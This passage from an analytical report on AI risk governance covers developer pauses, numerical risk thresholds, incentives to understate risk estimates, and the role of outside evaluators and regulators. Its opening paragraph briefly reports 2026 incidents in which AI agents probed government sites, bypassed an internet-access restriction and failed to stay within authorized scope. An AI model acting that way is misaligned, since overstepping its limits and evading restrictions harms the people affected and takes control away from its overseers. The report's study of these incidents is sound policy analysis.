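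Later that month OpenAI paused most other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). The Press Trust of India reported a different trigger, an agent getting around a restriction on internet access on September 20 (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

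| Decision | Reason or condition given |
|---|---|
| Anthropic narrows its promise to pause | Whether it has a significant lead over a competitor |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | An attack by its own agents |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | A crossed capability threshold, with limits on access |
| OpenAI pauses most other work on its best models | Incidents with agents, until it is confident in additional safeguards |
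| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behavior in internal tests |

These decisions can be right even though none of the reasons given is a probability of harm, an uncertainty interval or a comparison of losses. An incident can be such strong evidence that a careful calculation would not change the decision, especially when the pause is short. The developer in the running example loses 0.2 units per month of delay, so it would lose about 0.1 units in a two-week pause. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by as little as 0.005 percentage points.

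The missing numbers matter more for deciding when to resume. OpenAI said it would start again once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but "confident" can mean 80% or 99.9%. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 2,000 units and the safeguards either work perfectly or leave a 1% risk of one, the developer should resume when it is about 95% confident that they work. If they might instead leave a 10% risk, it should be about 99.5% confident. Outsiders could judge both the required confidence and the risk that remains if the safeguards don't fully work if the announcement stated them.

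A safety case, the structured argument described earlier, is one way to publish these numbers. Ziosi and colleagues note that some researchers want safety cases to show that the probability of a catastrophe stays below an acceptable limit while a model is in use. Several developers already use them for particular risks. But engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and a detailed argument about known dangers may create false confidence about unknown ones.

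### Incentives to lower the estimate or move the limit

A numerical limit gives a company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. In the earlier example with separate losses for the developer and society, the developer gained about $1.5 billion on average by releasing at a risk of 0.101%. If a regulator imposed the 0.05% threshold, the developer would lose that gain by reporting its risk honestly.

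The developer could easily bias the estimate downward. The estimate is the product of three probabilities, so lowering each by 21% halves it and brings it just below the threshold. When experts disagree about a step's probability by a factor of ten, nobody could prove whether it was 7.9% or 10%. The bias could arise without anyone lying, if the analysts check unwelcome assumptions more carefully than welcome ones.

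Koessler and colleagues count this incentive as an argument against risk thresholds. Capability thresholds have the same weakness, because a developer can stop looking for better ways to bring out a model's abilities once the test result is below the limit. The problem is less severe where outsiders can repeat the test.

A company can also change the limit. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders often could not tell a reasonable revision from a retreat. A change in the losses or new evidence about how a capability leads to harm would be a good reason for a revision, but finding that the next model will exceed the old limit would not. The EU code requires companies to record how and why they change their policies, which should make the difference easier to see.

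### Outside estimators

An outside estimator has less to gain from a low number, but only if the developer doesn't control who does the work. Suppose an honest evaluator's estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on 0.101%, with a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of that value. The chance that it falls below the 0.05% threshold is about 15%. If the developer consults five such evaluators independently and publishes only the lowest estimate, the chance rises to about 55%, and the published number is misleading even though every evaluator is honest.

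In many AI assessments described as external, the developer chooses and pays the assessor, sets the scope, and may be able to block publication of bad results. Ziosi and colleagues discuss several remedies, including shared or public funding, having a regulator assign assessors in rotation from a list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Rotation and the right to publish directly address the risk that a developer will choose the lowest of five estimates.

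The EU code includes some of these protections. Companies must give outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The companies still choose the evaluators, but they must publish the criteria they use to choose them.

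Outside evaluators have weaknesses too. They may know less about the model than its developer does, and giving them deeper access creates a risk of theft. Few organizations have the skills and computing power for the work. Evaluators' incentives can also make them too cautious, since people are more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a needless delay. That is a reason to ask evaluators for a probability and let someone else compare it with the losses.

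In nuclear regulation, the company that runs the plant usually estimates the risk, because it knows the plant best. Other experts review the analysis, and the NRC sets the limits and decides whether the evidence is good enough. In aviation, the FAA rather than the manufacturers sets the limit on catastrophic failures. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds for AI, because setting one means deciding how to weigh the public's possible losses against its benefits.

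AI companies have recently accepted more outside scrutiny, but mostly by choice. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Six companies then signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor can check whether a company kept to its own limit, but the auditor's approval provides little assurance about the risk if the company can change that limit before the next release.
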